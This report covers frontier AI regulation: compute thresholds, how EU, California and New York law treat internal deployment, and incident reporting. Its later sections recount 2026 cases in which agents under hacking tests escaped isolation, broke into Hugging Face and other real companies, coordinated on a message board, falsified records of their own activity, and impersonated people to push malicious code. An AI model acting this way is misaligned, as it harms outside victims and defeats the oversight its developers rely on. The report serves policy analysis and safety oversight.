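Under capability thresholds, a developer has to run the first tests before it knows how much containment a model needs, because testing is how it learns what the model can do. This hardly matters for most abilities. Asking a model chemistry questions in a closed environment is fairly safe whatever it answers. It matters more for hacking, because a good test gives the model tools and a target and tells it to attack. OpenAI's agents were taking this kind of test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

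The same gap exists during training. A model improves continuously but testers evaluate it only occasionally, so the latest results come from a slightly weaker model than the current one.

Test results also don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The August Risk Report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it lists the possibility that they do among its limitations. Another listed possibility is that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Open Philanthropy argues more broadly that threshold-based rules depend on accurate tests, and that testing is not on track to play the role these policies give it.

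Developers' main responses are to forecast a model's ability from earlier models, to add a safety margin, and to test more often.

Forecasting works reasonably well for average scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by checking whether each could have predicted results that were already known. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date, while others first estimate a model's general ability and derive the score from that. The paper predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of a well-known set of programming tasks by the start of 2026. The best published scores at that point were around 81%.

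Safety decisions depend more on the exceptions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The paper says the likely causes were more training compute and a research advance whose details Anthropic keeps private. An outsider extrapolating from earlier models would have missed the research advance, and even Anthropic might not have known its effect until there was a model to test.

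A safety margin deals with some of this. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, combined a margin with repeated testing. It measured progress in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase, and it would set the warning threshold low enough that a model just short of it would need about a sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore be tested again before it could become dangerous.

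That design assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic's own Risk Report now lists sudden changes with scale among the things that could prove it wrong. OpenAI has also pointed out that developers now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In those cases, counting compute would not show that a new test was due. OpenAI's answer is to automate more of its tests so that it can run them more often. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison addressed how often to test.

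OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests the simpler fix of treating an untested model as at least as capable as the last one. The company's monitoring rule for training and evaluations does this by covering any model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. OpenAI only has to accept that the new model is unlikely to be worse, without predicting how good it is. The 7 August decision then added a margin, so Astra spent 25 days under stricter controls before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

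This is probably the best of the available replies, but it has two weaknesses. It protects against a new model only as well as the old model's safeguards do, and before the summer OpenAI did not monitor all training and use involving tools. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to wait for proof that a model needs that much scrutiny, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

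### Why laws count computing power instead

Legislators have taken another way round the problem. They count the arithmetic operations that go into training and treat the total as a stand-in for capability. A developer knows this number roughly before training starts, because it follows from the plan. For the first and usually largest part of training, a common approximation is:

**operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

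Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is 10^26, so this model would get extra scrutiny in the EU but not in California.

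Applying a compute threshold requires no dangerous tests, a model's poor performance on tests cannot lower its compute figure, and an auditor can check that figure against records of chips and running time. The weakness of a compute threshold is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut it to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In the third year, a model with the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

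This seems to be happening already. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates have typically been too high. One such estimate, a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, put Mythos at around 10^27.

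Because of how SB 53 counts training compute, it is an overstatement to say that the law misses most of the models it was written for.

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to the model, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into parts. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, and reinforcement learning before its first release took another 2 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. If the company then trains the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases an upgrade, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the upgrade is covered, even though the latest round of training was small.

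Anthropic's figure seems to use a similar method, at least in part. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, that the figure includes the training that follows the base model. So reinforcement learning alone does not push these models over the threshold. It is still unclear whether the figure for an upgraded model also includes all the training of earlier versions, as California's count would. If it does, those models are below the threshold. If it covers only the training done for each release, some of them may be above it.

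"Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the models below the threshold are mainly versions of Opus, a less powerful line. A single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under SB 53 and bring company-wide duties. Any gap is therefore more likely to be in the duties that apply to individual models. A Claude model could advance the state of the art and still be exempt from those duties because it was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

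Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 operations probably catches nearly all of these models for now. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of them use "considerably less" than 10^26, which could still be well over 10^25. The AI Act's recitals also count more computation than California does, including computation spent generating artificial training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training. Most fine-tuning uses far less, even when it removes safeguards or adds a dangerous skill.

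The EU can also correct the classification of an individual model, while SB 53 provides no way to do this. Exceeding 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. California would have to change the definition instead, and under SB 53 a state department must recommend each year, from the start of 2027, whether to do so.

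OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability, in a proposal for pacing the whole industry. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first part of its training, and it reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses. Kaplan thinks it is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what makes them useful as agents. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking.

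## Does the law reach a model used only inside the company that built it?

Even when a model exceeds a law's compute threshold, many of the developer's duties can begin only at release. California and New York have laws that explicitly mention internal use. The EU AI Act doesn't, so whether it covers a developer's unreleased models depends on how one reads its definitions.

### "Own use" in the EU AI Act

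Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines those definitions one at a time in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo calls the question open but concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment.

The argument begins with Article 2, which applies the Act to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, including by supplying it for the provider's "own use". A developer that makes a system available to its own staff seems to fit that description. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between systems for customers and systems for employees, and Article 2 has no general exception for internal use.

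Suppose a Californian developer gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin. The Dublin engineers use it in the Union, so on this reading the developer has put it into service there. If the company then withdraws the agent from Dublin, the own-use argument fails. The Act might still apply, because another clause covers providers outside the Union when people inside it use a system's output. Dublin engineers who kept working with code the agent had written could meet that condition. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. The interpretation matters a lot because most of the leading developers are American.

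One of the Act's two research exclusions, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might claim this exemption for an agent that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the claim would usually fail, because the agent could have no other purpose, and because Recital 25 (an explanatory note that precedes the Act's articles) treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

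The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims at developing a product or improving its manufacture. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be scientific. Using an agent to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy is weak on scale, since scientific research can be very large, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is also hard to determine when a discovery about how models learn can end up in the next product.

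Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. If giving a system to staff counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends when they start working with it, which may be months before the public release. But it still covers earlier work, which may include the developer's first hacking tests. The exclusion doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions, but this exception seems meant for planned real-world trials, and developers intend hacking tests to stay isolated.

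### The difficulty with general-purpose models

Even if Pistillo is right about systems, few duties would follow from that alone. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, and writing code for an AI company is not normally one of them. The duties that matter most here, to assess and reduce systemic risk, apply to general-purpose models, and the Act's text supports Pistillo's argument less well for those models than for systems.

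Article 2 of the Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market, and does not mention putting them into service. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover unreleased models.

Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97. Companies usually build a model into a larger system with tools and permissions before using it internally, because a bare model can do little useful work. According to the recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties for models would then also apply. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Under the opposite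 reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones.

The strongest objection comes from the same recital, which also provides that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but doesn't directly answer the objection.

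How much the sentence exempts depends on what "essential" means. A model that sorts the company's expense claims would surely count as inessential. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product is harder to call inessential, although the company could reply that its engineers would otherwise have written the code. The condition about rights is hard to apply in advance, because an agent may affect nobody outside the company until it breaks into someone's computers.

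Under EU case law, recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The sentence Pistillo relies on and its exception are both in a recital, which weakens the arguments on both sides. The Act probably applies to an internal model that a company's products depend on, at least when staff in the EU use it. But in January 2026 Kwon and Casper described the key boundaries as untested, and a developer would have a respectable case for contesting that the Act applies.

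### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, before a model reaches the market. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also assess whether a model could automate AI research, and protect against models that carry out sabotage or copy themselves out of the company.

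The Code therefore applies well before the release date to a model that a company plans to release. It does not settle whether the law covers a model that the company intends to use only internally, because the Code covers only models already within the Act's scope.

Even for models within scope, regulators learn much less before release. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Serious incidents are an exception. Signatories must report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and this duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life.

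### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids the European puzzle by dealing with internal use separately. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Internal use is therefore not deployment and does not require the public transparency report that accompanies one. Other duties do cover internal use if the model exceeds the compute threshold and the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

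Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. It must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

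A company that puts its voluntary safety policy into this framework becomes legally bound to follow it. But the company largely decides what goes into the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

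The developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal for submitting them. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know can read them.

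Confidentiality is reasonable, since a good summary might describe weaknesses that a thief could use. The larger problem is that officials cannot easily tell whether a summary is accurate. They receive no test data, and a company that does fewer assessments has less to summarise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

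### Would companies have had to report the 2026 break-ins?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The limit drops to 24 hours when somebody could be about to die or be badly hurt. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
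- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The harm requirements make this list very narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident.

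The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine its elements and conclude that a duty to report is "far from clear". OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions to cheat on a test, which may or may not amount to deceiving the developer. The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than an event with mass casualties.

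Commentators also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the statutory wording supports them. The exception covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability.

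On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told the Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, but the difficulty over catastrophic risk remains, so the official's conclusion is still defensible. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an earlier incident that Reuters linked to OpenAI.

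Under the EU's Code, a company that had signed would have had more trouble arguing that it owed no report, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody dies and losses stay below a billion dollars. The company could still have argued that the Act didn't cover an unreleased model.

Arnold and Llerena think California's definition is circular. Officials need incident reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but a company has to report only if it already knows this. They would require companies to report loss of control and theft of weights even when no one is injured, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. A company could send a brief notice first and the details later. The state's form currently has to ask only for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies,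 and whether it involved internal use.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but now wants California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), also concludes that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and the federal government

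New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has nearly the same text as SB 53, including the duties on internal use. Kwon and Casper list the main differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The act lacks California's whistleblower protections and applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

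New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference to an event like the Hugging Face break-in, because the state defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California. Illinois uses the same wording in SB 315.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, looks tougher because it would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, both of which could arise in a system used only inside the company. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer", and its sanction is a ban on deploying a system that doesn't comply. Kwon and Casper read this to mean that a company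 that kept its system in-house would break the law by refusing to take part, but that the ban would not affect it.

The voluntary framework that a US executive order set in motion in June 2026 depends even more directly on release. It gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before they come out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice. But the access period is counted back from a release date, so it can't be applied to a model that its developer never plans to release.

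| | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators receive about internal models | What depends on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, with doubts about general-purpose models and use outside the EU | Safety framework; serious incident reports | Detailed Model Reports |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency reports |
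| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a link to the state | Risk summaries every three months; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Public transparency reports |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Yes, but without an effective sanction | Code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant systems |
| US voluntary framework | No | Nothing, unless a release is planned | Early access for the government |

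### Three gaps in all the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the European, state and proposed federal rules as they stood in January 2026 and found the same three gaps in each: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points in time, and regulators' lack of information.

The California and New York laws require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, but neither law defines "extensively." The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Ten engineers who let an agent work on the training code all day may create far more risk than 5,000 employees who use a chatbot to draft emails, yet by number of users, the chatbot would count as the more extensive use.

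Assessment at fixed points suits products released in numbered versions, but a company can change an internal system every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January. Throughout February the company trains it further, connects it to more tools and gives it new tasks. By March it may be substantially more capable, but no new disclosure is due if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary may mention the result, but without the data an official would need to check it. The EU's Code ties reassessment to material changes, which is better in principle, but the company still decides what is material.

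The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but this strong power is useless unless they know that the model exists and who built it. A public release would reveal both. Without one, a company could run a very capable system internally for years, and the government might learn of it only from a whistleblower. New York's register helps identify developers but doesn't show which systems they are running.

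Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does: whether the company relies on its work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Relabeling the project would not change the answers, but regulators would struggle to verify them. A limit on the total computing power spent running an internal model would be easier to check, though it would track risk less closely. Other dangerous industries protect trade secrets while allowing inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants.

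### What companies should report

Since the laws leave the content of internal-use reports largely to the companies, two groups of researchers have proposed what to put in them.

Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The report covers the threat of a model misbehaving by itself and the threat of an employee misusing or stealing one. For each threat, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity, the three headings METR uses. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes scores on software and research tasks. Motive covers tests that tempt the model to misbehave and records of past misbehaviour. Opportunity covers the model's permissions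 and how well the developer monitors it. The material on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing the defences against insiders could help an insider defeat them.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They recognise that companies won't want to answer everything, so they pick out four questions to put first:

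- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review is the most revealing of the four. The answer is a number, and if it fell, outsiders could see that the company was handing model development over to AI.

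Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. They adopt a suggestion from Maheshwari and colleagues that the length of a report should depend on how much the risk has changed, so a company whose models had barely improved could mostly reaffirm its previous report. The proposal would solve part of the January-to-March problem, although the company would still decide which changes were significant.

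Neither proposal can guarantee that a developer's report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because published claims leave a record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic for the confidential part of a report, which few people will read. Charnock and colleagues put more weight on outside access like METR's for its February–March 2026 risk report, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models.

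The two proposals also differ in how they treat models under test. Maheshwari and colleagues count safety testing as part of the internal period, and their definition of internal use covers unreleased models generally. Charnock and colleagues cover only models that do "privileged tasks", such as research, engineering or producing training data for the developer. This usefully includes public models when staff use them for such work, but omits models that are only being tested. The disclosures they propose would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in unless OpenAI's staff were already using it for their own work.

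## What harm have AI agents done during testing?

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which agents under test got into real organisations' computers. Nearly all of them happened in tests where a developer or an outside tester gives an agent a hacking challenge, typically to retrieve hidden data from a made-up company, and leaves it to work alone for hours. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from hacking with a model, because they want to measure everything it can do. The main protection for everyone else is then the isolation of the test from outside systems.

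### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two models took part in the break-in. Most of the damage came from a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI employees used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was about the same size and already available to customers, and it played a smaller part. OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, called the prototype a "pre-release model", which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that it "was never intended for public release".

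Neither model had the filters that OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning already covered many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that it did not cover these tests. The agents could install software only through a service inside the company's network. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without direct internet access, but they ended up with internet access and a message board of their own.

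Warning signs appeared during training, two months before the July break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent tried and failed to get round a block on internet access on 8 May. Four days later, another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May some agents reached the internet without permission, and others used six strangers' Hugging Face credentials to write to the site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the break-in more than six weeks later.

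A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test seized administrator control of the internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until 4 July, when they overloaded and crashed the service. Responders discovered the takeover only after the crash. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained access to the internet.

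The restart looks like the worst decision in this sequence, though that is easier to see in hindsight. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over one of its own systems. It treated this mainly as a software flaw, which it repaired. The company now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, the machines behind the live service, and gained full control of at least one. Within 13 hours, they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live software.

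GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did less. They ran code on one server and copied a small amount of private data to a public page. Hugging Face's controls stopped them when they tried to go further.

The agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services. They used two of the accounts to relay or store material and only read what was in the other two.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Some refused, and OpenAI quotes agents that judged the attack unethical and left the board. A few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

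METR's investigators found falsified entries, all small, in about 7% of the agents' records they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements seem to conflict, although they may refer to different records.

For the investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the warning signs during training or what the agents later did to OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the only source for both.

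The agents also did serious damage inside OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers, and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but trained differently, did at least part of this. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its products.

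### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and its security team stopped the activity and disclosed the breach on 16 July. At that point it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved.

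On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents' behaviour inside its own network, but at first nobody connected this to the break-in. On 20 July staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day.

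OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to learn that its agents were the intruders, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not been investigating at the same time. Once OpenAI knew, it disclosed this quickly.

Shutting the prototype down took longer. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI apparently did not have a complete list of where its unreleased models were running.

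### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it published a fuller account that raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. They involved four models: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

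All seven runs were hacking tests of the kind Anthropic carries out before releasing a model, in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released versions, but they kept their safety training. A configuration error left them connected to the internet, though they had been told they had no access. Neither company noticed the error, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

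Mythos 5 affected the most people outside its test. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the library's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. Earlier in the run, the model had tried and failed to get money online.

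Opus 4.7 probably did the most damage to a single victim. In four runs it attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the made-up target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

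The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real, which Opus 4.7 had not done.

The fourth and earliest case occurred in January, when the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less deeply than the others, and its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe.

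None of these break-ins set off an alarm at Anthropic when they happened, and the victims don't seem to have noticed them either. On 27 July Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations it then knew about, and the two it reached had not detected anything. By September it had notified everyone affected.

The January incident went unnoticed for around seven months, and Anthropic's first search missed it. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, which has since agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to read. That review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

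That is fairly good evidence that there were not many similar break-ins, but it is weaker evidence for ruling out a few more, because Claude also did the reading in the first search, which missed a case.

The first search found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. One of the six put malicious software on 15 strangers' machines. A developer would be pleased with a one-in-23,500 rate for most faults, but a company that tests on this scale should expect such an event several times a year.

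Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no attempt at concealment in any of its four incidents. Between July and September, its view of the causes shifted from a mainly operational failure towards misalignment in the models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Anthropic's account leaves out another case involving Mythos 5 because it happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and switched off the developers' filters.

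AISI had left the internet open to all the agents, so none of them escaped from a test environment. But AISI had not authorised them to act against real people and organisations, which they did in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

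In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom grew suspicious and opened the file on an isolated system.

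AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it found that some actions had limited effects on outside systems and that in several cases the agent failed only because an alert person stopped it. One of the mildest cases of the summer could have become one of the worst if a careless maintainer had accepted the malicious code, since anyone who used the project might then have installed it.

AISI also caught its case faster than anyone else. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. The detection was still partly luck, because the alarm was a general one that AISI had not designed to watch agents during tests. By then the agents had been active for three days. They had started four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and AISI admits that it should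 have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved.

On 4 August, AISI published its findings and another outside tester reported cases. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some attempts to get into other organisations' systems succeeded. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that two of its outside testing partners had seen its models exceed the intended limits, in tests that sometimes used lowered safeguards.

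### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement to CNN, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. A source told CNN (2026) that Meta's models get limited internet access in some tests, but that this test had a rare fault in its set-up.

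Little else about the case is certain. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", and Meta did not name the victim. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Muse Spark had changed the victim's internal systems. That would make the case more serious than one where a model only viewed a company's systems, but the claim comes from a single anonymous source.

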